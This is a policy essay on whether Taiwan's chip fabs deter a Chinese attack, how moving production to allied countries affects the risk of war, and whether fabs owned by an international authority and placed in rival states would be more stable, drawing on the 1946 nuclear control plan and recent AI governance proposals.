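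A treaty could define a violation by its effect, for example as any obstruction that left the fabs with less than ten days of fuel. This would resemble the American delegation's idea in 1946 of broadening the definition of "armed attack" to cover preliminary steps, and it would set a visible threshold for a gradual restriction of fuel. But a gas shortage like the one in 2026 might cross the threshold without any Chinese involvement, so someone would still have to establish the cause. China could also restrict fuel without violating the treaty by keeping the supply just above ten days.

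## Do Taiwan's fabs deter an attack, and does building elsewhere weaken or strengthen peace?

Taiwan's fabs have no treaty protection, but many Taiwanese believe that having them keeps the island safe. They call this the "silicon shield", a phrase that the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. The idea is that China holds back because it needs the chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan for the same reason. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) presents Addison's idea mainly as a claim that the United States and its partners would have a strong motive to defend an industry they relied on.

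Allied dispersal means building company-owned leading-edge fabs in the United States and friendly countries. It matters mainly for America's reasons to defend Taiwan, because a fab in Arizona can replace some of the chips that Americans now buy from Taiwan but would be very unlikely to keep supplying China after a Chinese attack.

### China's need for the chips

A war would hurt China. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation, a Polish think tank, cites a Bloomberg estimate that a large war over Taiwan would cost the world economy about $10 trillion, nearly 10 percent of annual output. But that is the cost of the whole war, and a war would close shipping lanes and probably bring sanctions even if Taiwan made no chips. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much the fabs add to China's caution.

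The long peace doesn't show that the fabs deter an attack. China has not invaded Taiwan since the Communists won the mainland in 1949, but TSMC opened only in 1987. For the first 38 years something else must have held China back, such as the American navy or a shortage of landing ships.

*Taiwan Strait and the Semiconductor Crisis* points out that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips has not stopped its military drills around the island. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that the fabs deter an attack, because drills leave the fabs running, and a government that wants to keep its chip supply could still rehearse an invasion.

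Beijing's motives are a bigger problem for the idea. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), Sherry Hsiao argues that China wanted Taiwan long before AI chips became important, and that President Xi has tied his personal legacy to unification. She also reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. Such a ban would make little sense if China were planning a war to get TSMC's capacity, and it would leave China with less to lose if the fabs stopped.

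American export controls have the same effect, and Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025. A threat to cut off supplies deters China only while it still receives them, and the United States and Taiwan have already cut off much of its supply of the best AI chips. China still receives chips for phones and other consumer goods, so the threat of losing those can still deter it.

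Washington partly reversed course in December 2025 by allowing approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, an older AI processor that TSMC makes. In principle, such sales again give China something to lose if it attacks Taiwan. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that the sales are unlikely to create lasting dependence, because Chinese developers have shown they can move to different chips within months.

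The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains a government only while its leaders expect it to continue. If they depend heavily on a supply and expect to lose it, they may go to war to secure it. A common example is Japan, which seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies after the United States cut off its oil in 1941. By this reasoning, export controls could turn China's dependence on Taiwan from a restraint into a motive to attack.

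### Supply chains that a conqueror cannot capture

An occupier can pump oil from a captured oilfield but may not be able to make chips in a captured fab. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that this difference makes an invasion of Taiwan self-defeating, because the fabs need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software, which an army in Taiwan cannot capture. If TSMC could make leading-edge chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, the paper argues, China would have a good reason to invade, because it could take the fabs and jump to the technological frontier.

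They therefore argue that chokepoints deter war, and reject the usual view that trade in general does. A chokepoint is a step where one company or country has a near-monopoly on something that others cannot replace. In their view, a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is far more vulnerable than one that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable lithography optics, because buyers can find other steel, just as Russia found other buyers for its energy after 2022.

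Earlier research on trade and war had conflicting results. Katherine Barbieri found in 1996 that heavy trade dependence made military disputes more likely, while John Oneal and Bruce Russett found in 1997 that countries that traded more were less likely to fight. Pham and Scholten explain the disagreement by arguing that total trade volume mixes goods that a conqueror can take with goods that it cannot.

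*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) compares international crises to see which ones escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether certain conditions were present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. It also includes a case study of the chip supply chain and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. The paper concludes that complex international supply chains tend on the whole to keep the peace, and that bringing production home could unintentionally make war more likely.

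The comparison covers crises in general, so it does not rest on examples chosen to fit the conclusion. But countries that build supply chains together may already have had friendlier relations. Looking only at crises also leaves out the disputes that trade kept from becoming crises, which could hide part of trade's effect. Few past crises probably involved a monopoly like ASML's. The chip case mostly illustrates the mechanism, since nobody yet knows how the dispute over Taiwan will end.

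Their argument covers only the capability gain, though, and chokepoints would not stop a Chinese government from shutting the fabs to slow American AI.

The chokepoints may not last, either. A captured fab would become more valuable to China if Chinese engineers turned their prototype EUV light source into a working machine, or if foreign suppliers moved their factories to Taiwan to be near TSMC. Bringing suppliers to Taiwan might be a sensible way to protect its production in peacetime, but it would let an invader capture more of the supply chain.

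### America's need for the chips

The United States has fought over a vital supply before. In 1991 it led the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known oil at the time. That surely helped persuade distant governments that Kuwait mattered, though oil was not the only reason for the war.

Some American politicians have explicitly tied Taiwan's defence to its chips. Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, said in 2023 that the United States should defend Taiwan until it no longer needed the island's semiconductors, which he thought possible by 2028. He was an outlier and lost the nomination, but Taiwanese who worry about losing their fabs fear exactly this position.

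However, American protection of Taiwan is much older than Taiwan's chip industry. President Truman sent the navy into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, and President Clinton sent two carrier groups during the crisis of 1996, when few people outside the electronics industry had heard of TSMC. The United States evidently has other reasons to care about Taiwan, including its own reputation with allies and the military importance of the island's position.

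AI has made the economic reason much stronger. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, AMD's Helios system also depends on Taiwanese companies, and OpenAI chose TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip. Hsiao concludes that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. She wants American officials to use this dependence to argue, at home and in talks with Beijing, that stability in the strait is good for business.

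But a war over the fabs would probably halt their production. Iraqi troops burned Kuwait's oil wells, but the oil stayed in the ground and production recovered after the war. Taiwan's fabs would take far longer to rebuild. A president who cared only about chips would therefore have a strong reason to prevent a war but a weaker reason to join one. If China imposed a quarantine but let the chips through, that president might even prefer a settlement on Beijing's terms.

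Dependence can also cause resentment, and an ally that feels cheated may be less willing to protect Taiwan. President Trump has claimed that Taiwan "took" America's chip industry, and an American scholar replied that the two are partners, as Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. are semiconductor partners, not rivals* (2026) reported.

Lyle Goldstein worries that Taiwan's fabs could draw the United States into a war with China. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), he argues that protecting TSMC's plants cannot justify such a war, because China has nuclear weapons and cares much more about the island than the United States does. He welcomes the new fabs in Arizona but fears that TSMC's investment could come to look like "a large bribe" that pulls the United States into Taiwan's defence.

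Others accept that the fabs matter but don't want Taiwan to rely on them. David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). He also warned against spending too little on asymmetric defence, meaning relatively cheap weapons that a small force can use against a large one. *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* (Campbell, 2026) describes Taiwan's bet on drone swarms as well as advanced chips, and the political and commercial obstacles to both.

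### Washington's terms for moving production

American governments of both parties have responded to the danger by trying to bring fabs to the United States. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, asked in 2025, "If you can't make your own chips, how can you defend yourself?" *Can Lutnick's Chip-for-Chip Idea Work?* (Brazil, 2025) reports that he wanted half of the advanced chips Americans use to come from American fabs and half from Taiwan, and that Taiwan did not accept this split. By early 2026 he said his goal was to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. That looks out of reach, since TrendForce forecasts that the United States will have about 28 percent of advanced capacity by 2030.

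Under Lutnick's original "chip for chip" proposal, a company building a fab in the United States could import as many chips duty-free as the new fab would make. The waiver would end once the fab reached volume production, and companies that then failed to match their imports with American-made chips could face duties of up to 100 percent.

The deal the two sides signed in January 2026 is much easier on Taiwanese companies. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet*, the companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan promised another $250 billion in credit guarantees. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent and offered duty-free quotas for chips. The two schemes would apply to a new fab with a planned capacity of 20,000 wafers a month as follows.

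| Duty-free imports a month | During construction | After completion |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's 2025 proposal | 20,000 wafers' worth | None |
| January 2026 deal | 50,000 wafers' worth | 30,000 wafers' worth |

If a company finishes the fab, sells all its output in the United States and fills its import quota, 20,000 of every 50,000 wafers' worth of chips it sells there, or 40 percent, will be American-made. Lutnick's goal was also 40 percent, but of Taiwan's whole chip supply chain. The quota shrinks when construction ends, so a company that wants to keep importing as much has a reason to start another fab.

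The deal does not require TSMC to close anything in Taiwan. A company can earn its quota in Arizona and keep expanding at home, as TSMC is doing. The deal therefore encourages companies to disperse production by adding plants, which changes Taiwan's share more slowly than moving them would.

The U.S. Department of Commerce credited the deal with the extra $100 billion that TSMC pledged in July. Tariffs probably influenced the company, but mostly as a threat. The 25 percent duty that took effect in January 2026 covers a narrow group of advanced logic chips and exempts imports for American data centres, so importers paid hardly any of it on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of the year, according to Hsiao (2026), *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, in the trade paper Digitimes. Officials were reconsidering the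 exemption by August. According to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said in September that companies that made chips in the United States would escape the coming duties and others should expect to pay them.

The general tariff has changed more often. After it lost its legal basis, Washington replaced it with a temporary 10 percent tariff on all countries, which ran until 24 July. On 25 November American trade officials proposed a new rate of up to 15 percent for Taiwan, again with an exemption for chips (張, 2026, *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣*). They justified it partly by accusing Taiwan of using industrial plans to support high-tech manufacturing. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, expects the final rate in early 2027 (郭, 2026, *美301產能調查出爐 對台關稅適用15%不疊加*). A fab takes four or five years to build, so companies are choosing sites without knowing what tariffs their chips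 will face when production starts.

In Taiwan the argument is about security as much as jobs. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the National Science and Technology Council, has said Taiwan will not let its chip industry be "hollowed out", and Cheng has called Lutnick's goal unrealistic. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*, many Taiwanese fear that the United States will have less reason to defend them once it no longer needs their chips. The rule that keeps TSMC's newest processes in Taiwan is one way to prolong that need.

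### A club of trusted hosts

Washington has also organised the other countries in the supply chain through Pax Silica, a declaration it launched in December 2025. The first supporters included Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. By June 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories, according to 中央社 CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026). Taiwan attended that month's summit but had not signed. Focus Taiwan reported that Taiwan had endorsed the declaration's principles in a joint statement with the United States in January, but that the statement left open whether Taiwan would ever sign.

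The declaration is not binding and assigns no plants. It influences where plants are built through the political test it applies to host countries. At the June summit, a senior American diplomat said advanced chips and AI infrastructure must stay with trusted partners, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). The Elcano Royal Institute sees a division between allies, which help build the supply chain, and clients, which may buy from it. It expects allies to get priority in a disruption.

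Pax Silica almost reverses the 1946 plan's siting rule by keeping the most advanced plants in friendly countries. It is not intended to create a strategic balance with China and cannot do so.

It could make conquest less rewarding, though. The signatories include the countries that make EUV machines, photoresist and most high-bandwidth memory, and a captured fab would need all three. If they agreed in advance to cut off supplies to any fab that China seized, Beijing could be more confident that they would use the chokepoints Pham and Scholten describe. A declaration of shared principles does not commit them to this, so each government would still have to decide whether to give up its sales to China.

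### What allied dispersal changes

Most obviously, dispersal means the world would lose fewer chips if Taiwan's plants stopped. But output after a shutdown would depend on whichever stage, logic or packaging, had less capacity left outside Taiwan. The table assumes that the two stages have matching capacity today, that neither has any to spare and that memory is plentiful.

| Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic | Taiwan's share of advanced packaging | World output left if Taiwan stops |
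|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 40% |

In this example, moving a quarter of Taiwan's share of logic chip production abroad does not help secure the supply of AI chips until packaging moves too. In June 2026, TSMC signed an agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand advanced packaging in the United States over ten years. That agreement may therefore do as much for American security as another fab.

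Dispersal would also reduce what an attacker could gain by cutting off others' chip supply. In the earlier one-year comparison, stopping Taiwan's fabs cut everyone else's lead over China in AI chips from 21:1 to 12:1. If plants elsewhere kept up 40 percent of normal output, the lead would fall only to about 16:1. This helps peace if anyone in Beijing sees the fabs mainly as a way to hurt American AI.

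Building fabs elsewhere may also weaken deterrence. When a war over Taiwan threatens carmakers and phone companies around the world, their governments have a reason to warn Beijing against it. If those governments expect to lose less, they may press less hard, and Beijing may expect milder sanctions. China's own losses would hardly change, since the new fabs would be in countries that would probably stop selling to it.

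The effect of dispersal on America's willingness to fight is harder to predict. Taiwanese fears are reasonable, because a country usually takes fewer risks to protect something it can replace. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that Washington does not want a shortage of chips for its weapons to leave it unable to fight over Taiwan. A secure supply at home would remove that obstacle and make fighting less damaging to the United States, but it would also give the country less to fight for. Nobody can say with confidence which effect would matter more to a president.

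How far Goldstein's worry applies may also depend on timing. TSMC's American fabs depend on research, engineers and packaging in Taiwan, and while they do, each new American plant adds to what the United States would lose if Taiwan fell. America's stake in Taiwan could therefore rise for some years before it declines, and it may never decline much if Taiwan keeps the newest processes.

A simple bargaining model shows why less dependence could help the United States in negotiations and still make war more likely. The political scientist James Fearon used one in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to ask why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose Taiwan's political status is worth 100 to China and 100 to the American and Taiwanese side, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 30 by fighting. War is then worth 50 − 30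 = 20 to each side, so both do better with any settlement that gives China between 20 and 80 and the other side the rest.

Now suppose new fabs cut the cost of war for the American and Taiwanese side to 10. War is then worth 40 to them, so they will concede no more than 60, and the range of settlements both sides prefer to war shrinks from 20–80 to 20–60. They can more easily refuse Chinese demands. But neither side knows exactly how much the other will accept, and a narrower range makes it more likely that one will demand too much and start a war.

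In *The Fragmentation Paradox*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) reach a similar result with a much fuller model, which combines negotiations to avoid war with current trade data. They find that thirty years of growing dependence on China have made disputes more costly for the United States. Reducing that dependence through tariffs could lower the concessions needed to keep the peace, but could also weaken both countries' reasons for restraint. Applying this result to fabs in Taiwan is an extrapolation, since the study covers trade between the United States and China, but it does support Pham and Scholten's warning that reshoring may have drawbacks.

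### The temptation to attack early

Building a second chip industry takes years, and everyone can watch its progress, so China might attack before the work is finished, while stopping Taiwan's fabs would still do the most damage.

Fearon's work explains when such a preventive war makes sense. A government whose position is getting worse would like a settlement that lasts, but its rival cannot convincingly promise to honour generous terms after becoming stronger. Robert Powell developed the point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know exactly how strong the other is. The weakening side attacks if

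value of war now > best terms it can get before the shift + what it can secure afterwards.

For Taiwan, the answer depends on whether China's position really gets worse. We can extend the earlier example to include denial, meaning the benefit to Beijing of stopping the fabs. All the figures are invented. Taiwan is again worth 100 to Beijing, which loses 30 by going to war. Denial adds a benefit of 15, which falls to 5 once other countries have enough plants.

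| Situation | China's chance of winning | Benefit from denial | Value of war to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 15 | 35 |
| Later, with only the fabs changed | 50% | 5 | 25 |
| Later, with the United States less willing to fight | 65% | 5 | 40 |
| Later, with Taiwan better armed | 40% | 5 | 15 |

If only the fabs change, war becomes worth 10 points less to China, which gives it some reason to attack early. But if dispersal also makes the United States less willing to fight, as many Taiwanese fear, China's chances improve and it should wait. In this example, a rise of 10 percentage points in its chance of winning cancels the loss. The warnings that dispersal will make America abandon Taiwan and that it will provoke an early attack therefore work against each other.

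The speed of the change also matters. If the benefit from denial falls by 10 points over ten years, China loses one point by waiting another year. Waiting would be worthwhile if its forces' chance of winning rose by more than one percentage point in that year. A military recovering from a purge of its commanders might well expect such a gain. China's own chip industry also improves with time, which reduces the damage a war would do to China.

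For the fabs to tempt China into an early war, its leaders would have to believe all of the following:

- denying chips to the United States and its partners would bring a large benefit now and a much smaller one within a few years;
- neither a weaker American commitment nor stronger Chinese forces would make up for that loss;
- no agreement, for example on chip exports or Taiwan's status, could compensate China for waiting;
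- a war now would be better than continued peace, and not just better than a war later.

The last belief is the hardest to hold, because a government can be sure that its chances are declining and still prefer never to fight. ODNI judges that China has no fixed timeline for unification and that its officials see a high risk that a landing would fail, which suggests that this describes Beijing fairly well.

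An attack on Taiwan would also do little to stop the shift. In a typical preventive war, the attacker tries to destroy its rival's growing strength, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But fabs in Arizona would survive the loss of Taiwan, although they would struggle without its engineers and packaging, and the United States would certainly build more. An attack would let China use its power to deny chips before that power faded, but would not preserve that power.

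The AI race makes the first belief more plausible. If leaders thought that whoever led in AI over the next three years would dominate for decades, even a temporary chip shortage that slowed their rivals would seem enormously valuable. Hsiao warns that American fabs may not make a meaningful difference before the competition reaches a decisive stage, and an attacker in a hurry might think the same. But she also reports that China has been closing the gap in AI models since May, and a government that expects to catch up anyway has less reason to start a war to slow its rivals.

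*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes a series of role-playing games about AI races. In about a third of the most recent rounds, China invaded Taiwan and took TSMC's fabs, mainly because of computing power. This set American and other Western AI companies back considerably, and China sometimes gained if it could restart production. The games show that people who focus on AI readily think of seizing the fabs. But they are poor evidence of what Beijing would do, because its leaders have many other things to lose and can't undo a real war.

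In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the world's reliance on Taiwan for high-end AI chips a strategic vulnerability and urge countries to build fabs on their own territory. The risk of an early attack is a reason to shift production out of Taiwan quickly and to move packaging along with the fabs. It is a weak reason to leave everything in Taiwan, because an attacker's benefit from cutting off other countries' chips would then stay high indefinitely.

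The same argument would also count against selling Taiwan missiles. In the table, better Taiwanese defences reduce the value to China of a later war by 10 points, as much as new fabs do, so they give China an equally strong reason to attack before they arrive. People who favour defending Taiwan rarely conclude that it should stay weak. They try to shorten the dangerous period by delivering the weapons sooner.

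## Would fabs owned by an international authority and placed in rival states be more stable?

Spreading fabs only among allies would not create a balance between the two camps, because China would still have no fab that uses EUV machines. An authority like the one proposed in 1946 could, in theory, create that balance by owning leading-edge fabs in several countries, including rivals. Each host government would know that the others had similar plants.

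None of the best-known proposals for governing AI internationally recommends placing internationally owned fabs in rival states. Several draw on the 1946 plan, but they mostly adopt its idea of international control and leave out its rule for spreading plants across countries.

### What AI proposals say about where to build

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, come closest to reviving the 1946 plan. Under their "International Monopoly", a single international body would hold the resources needed to develop the most powerful AI. They suggest it might take control of the supply chains for advanced chips and monitor where the chips go. The body could then inspect less intrusively, because it would not have to check what each government was doing with its computers. They conclude that it is too early to tell whether a monopoly,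 verified limits or a non-proliferation treaty is most feasible.

They mention location only in passing. They say that if the monopoly kept its equipment somewhere vulnerable, any major power could threaten to bomb the site and would therefore have a "killswitch". They note that Taiwan's fabs are already in roughly this position.

Relying on being able to bomb a seized fab is almost the opposite of the 1946 safeguard, which let other states respond to a seizure with the plants on their own territory. This killswitch would work poorly for a fab in Arizona or Shanghai, since bombing it would mean attacking a nuclear power. A fab in a small, exposed country is easier to destroy, but any state able to destroy it can also threaten everyone else's supply. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Taiwan as a warning against letting the market decide where such plants are built.

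The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has no rule on where fabs should be located either. Its Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The treaty would still affect where fabs are built, because any transfer of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval, although members could normally sell each other chips. The United States could therefore block an EUV machine bound for Shanghai, and China could block one bound for Arizona. Unless both agreed to changes, fabs would stay mostly where they were when the treaty took effect.

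Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would keep production in a few friendly countries. His Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import the best AI chips only if they followed international safety rules. He sees an advantage in the key producers all being in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because few governments would have to take part. He admits that the agreement could look as unfair as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and could antagonise China. He responds that it would offer China a way to regain access to the chips, which current export controls do not, but it would not give China a fab.

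The most explicit siting rule is for data centres. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project, led by the United States, to build AI that can do nearly all human work. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to shutdown switches for the data centres in case the American government tried to take them over. Lilienthal's board reasoned similarly. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

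Most other proposals rely on counting and inspecting. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposed AI agreements, including the draft treaty on superintelligence. It lists fab inspections, production caps and export controls on equipment, but has no category for where fabs should be located. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites the Atomic Development Authority as a precedent for a body that holds dangerous technology, but in a footnote about widening access to AI.

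### Three maps of the world's fabs

The figures below are illustrative shares of leading-edge logic capacity. The top row shows today's shares, rounded. The middle row shows the shares if the plans for Arizona and Japan succeed and Europe gets a leading-edge fab. The bottom row shows the shares if an international authority owns five fabs of equal capacity.

| | Taiwan | United States | South Korea and Japan | Europe | China | Neutral state |
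|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in Taiwan | 80% | 10% | 10% | – | – | – |
| Allied dispersal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| International dispersal | 20% | 20% | – | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The next table shows how much of that capacity different states could seize. The number after each percentage is the share measure, *s*/(1 − *s*). If the state that seizes the capacity stops supplying other countries, the percentage is also the share of world output that everyone else loses.

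| | Largest seizure by one host | United States and its allies, with Taiwan | China, after conquering Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration in Taiwan | 80% (4) | 100% (no capacity outside) | 80% (4) |
| Allied dispersal | 40% (0.67) | 100% (no capacity outside) | 40% (0.67) |
| International dispersal | 20% (0.25) | 60% (1.5) | 40% (0.67) |

International dispersal works best against a single host country that seizes the plant on its territory. It also leaves the American camp with much less than the whole industry, but still more than half, as critics of the 1946 plan feared.

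International dispersal does no better than allied dispersal against a Chinese conquest of Taiwan, because China would end up with 40 percent of leading-edge capacity either way. It does worse if the captured fabs in Taiwan stop working, which is likely. China would then have no leading-edge capacity under allied dispersal, but under international dispersal it would still have the plant on its own soil, with a third as much capacity as everyone else had left.

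Each way of distributing fabs also has opponents. Concentrating them in Taiwan suits its government, but American officials regard it as a danger, and companies everywhere risk losing their chip supply.

Washington is funding dispersal among its allies. According to Kuo, in *Trump administration's 'Pax Silica' fund*, the United States has committed $250 million to a fund for chip, AI and mineral supply chains, as the start of a voluntary consortium that could attract up to $1 trillion from its partners. Many Taiwanese fear they would lose their protection under this arrangement. Beijing would object because its rivals could still cut off its chip supply completely. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Boudreaux and colleagues similarly concluded from the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one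 country's technological lead.

International dispersal would have the most opponents. TSMC, Samsung and Intel would lose their best plants to the authority, and South Korea and Japan would have no leading-edge fab. Washington would have to abandon export controls that Belfield says have strong support in both American parties. Countries without a plant might not trust the authority either. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the Global South to hesitate before giving such a body so much power, because a few rich states could capture it.

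China would have its own complaint about how the plants were counted. Since it claims Taiwan, it might say that it already hosted two of the five fabs, or refuse to sign a treaty that listed Taiwan as a separate host. The draft treaty on superintelligence suggests a way around part of this problem. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and international inspectors visit its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States. A similar arrangement could probably cover inspections of a fab, though it would not settle whose quota the fab counted towards.

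### Should one of the fabs be in China?

The first argument for putting a fab in China is fairness. If only one side's friends host plants, the other side has no reason to accept the arrangement, and China could hardly be expected to give up building its own industry in return for a promise of deliveries. A plant on Chinese soil would be better security than a promise, as Iran's experience with the French plant Eurodif suggests.

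It could also give Beijing something to lose. Suppose the treaty entitles China to a share *e* of the authority's worldwide output, that the plant in China has a share *h* of world capacity, and that after a seizure it keeps running at a fraction *r* of its normal rate. China gets more chips by seizing the plant only if

*h* × *r* > *e*.

If China hosted one of five equal plants, *h* would be 20 percent. If it seized the plant, and the plant ran at half speed after foreign engineers and suppliers left, China would get 10 percent of normal world output. With an entitlement of 20 percent, it would lose half its chips by seizing the plant. The same condition applies to every host, which suggests that no country should be entitled to much less than the plant on its territory makes, a rule the 1946 consultants did not need.

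A treaty that capped AI chips would complicate this, because whoever seized a plant could switch its other production to AI chips. AI chips took up about an eighth of advanced logic production in 2025. If logic capacity were the only limit, a fab with that mix of products could make about eight times as many AI dies by dropping everything else, and *r* for AI chips would be far above 1. Shortages of memory and packaging would limit the increase.

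The strongest reason not to build in China is that the plant would spread know-how. Several thousand people would work there, many of them Chinese, and they would learn how to run EUV machines and get good yields from a leading-edge process. Some would later take jobs at SMIC or Huawei's suppliers. The authority could keep its most sensitive files abroad, as TSMC does for its fab in Nanjing, but engineers would still remember what worked. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it implausible that even American AI companies could fully protect their secrets from a rival superpower, and a factory's secrets would presumably be harder to protect inside that superpower.

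The host would also seize the plant under much better conditions than a conqueror would find in Taiwan. The power would stay on and local staff could keep coming to work. Wafers already in the plant would continue through it, so chips might keep coming out from the first day, as ships kept passing through the Suez Canal after Egypt nationalized it in 1956. Output would then fall as spare parts and photoresist ran out.

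In late 2025, the world was making chips with the computing power of about 15 million H100s a year. If five plants shared that output equally, each would make the equivalent of 3 million H100s a year, or 250,000 a month. A seized plant that could run for six months without foreign supplies would make 1.5 million, more than the 1.1 million that Epoch AI could attribute to China at the end of 2025. The other four plants would make 6 million over the same period. The authority could shorten the time a seized plant could run by keeping only small stocks of parts on site, but ordinary delays would then be more likely to stop production.

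The draft treaty on superintelligence treats chips and chipmaking machines differently because of this kind of danger, especially the risk that a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. AI chips typically last only a few years, but a fab can keep making new ones for many more years.

A fab in China might still be acceptable if it persuaded Beijing to stop building an independent chip industry, but that seems doubtful. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a supply chain already splitting into American-led and Chinese halves as both governments try to depend less on each other. After the takeovers at Nexperia, each side of the company quickly built what it lacked. If Beijing accepted the authority's fab, it would probably keep funding SMIC too, and SMIC would benefit from the people the fab trained.

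Guaranteeing China a supply of chips might provide much of the benefit of a fab there at lower risk. If Washington were prepared to let China have a fab, it should also be prepared to offer this guarantee, perhaps using an authority-owned plant in a neutral country. The other members could stop deliveries if China broke the treaty, but they could not take back what Chinese engineers had learned from a fab in China. The weakness, as Iran discovered, is that Beijing would have to trust others to keep delivering during a quarrel. The case for a fab in China is therefore strongest if Beijing would refuse any treaty without one and could build a competitive fab within a few years anyway. If China is still ten years from building one, hosting the plant would teach its engineers a great deal that they don't yet know.

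### What a siting rule would have to settle

Lilienthal's board left the details of the strategic balance to the negotiators. Negotiators of a chip treaty would first have to decide what to balance. Wafers are easy to count but are a poor unit, because a fab can switch from phone chips to AI chips, and a fab that is years behind another can process just as many wafers. Finished AI chips, weighted by computing power, are closer to what governments care about. The treaty would have to count what each country could make in an emergency, not just what it made last year. In practice, that means measuring capacity at the scarcest stage of production, currently memory or packaging.

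A limit for each country is simple to write. A limit for each alliance is harder, mainly because Taiwan's plants count towards whichever side controls them. Let *W* be the share of capacity in the United States and its allies apart from Taiwan, *C* the share in China, *T* the share in Taiwan and *N* the share in neutral countries. If neither camp is to have half the world's capacity even with Taiwan's plants, then

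*W* + *T* < ½ and *C* + *T* < ½.

Adding these gives *W* + *C* + 2*T* < 1. Since all four shares add to 1, *T* must be smaller than *N*, so neutral countries need more capacity than Taiwan. Five equal fabs fail this test, because Taiwan and the neutral state have 20 percent each. One division that passes is 30 percent for the United States and its allies, 30 percent for China, 15 percent for Taiwan and 25 percent for neutral countries. Each camp would then have 45 percent if it controlled Taiwan's plants.

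It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to that, or Taiwan letting its share fall from about 80 percent to 15. Neutral hosts are also getting scarcer. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates might have been candidates, but both have backed the American-led Pax Silica declaration. Any shares would also need regular review. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that international institutions tend to reflect the distribution of power when they are founded, and that states contest them more as power shifts.

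The negotiators would also have to decide whether each host gets every stage of production. Copying the whole chain would be a huge task, since making a chip can involve as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to the OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. It would also weaken security, because each plant would be more useful to whoever seized it. An example with six hosts and only two stages, logic and packaging, shows the trade-off.

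| Arrangement | What a lone seizer can finish | What everyone else loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every host does both stages | 17% of world output | 17% |
| Three hosts do logic, three do packaging | Only chips already partly made | 33% |
| One host does all the packaging, five do logic | Only chips already partly made | Up to 100% |

Under the middle arrangement, no single host could make chips alone or stop everyone else from making them. But two allied hosts, one with each stage, could together finish a third of the world's chips. The treaty would therefore have to spread the stages so that allies needed something from outside their own camp. High-bandwidth memory would be a natural choice, but nearly all its makers are in the American camp.

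Defining seizure would be harder than it was in 1946. A military takeover would count, but a treaty that ignored administrative measures like those at Nexperia would miss the most likely kind of seizure. One test would be whether the authority still decides who enters the plant, what it makes and where the chips go. A government that took away any of these powers for longer than an agreed period, perhaps two weeks, would have seized the plant, whatever legal form it used. The treaty would also need to treat conquest of a host country, or a blockade that stopped a plant from operating, as a violation by the attacker.

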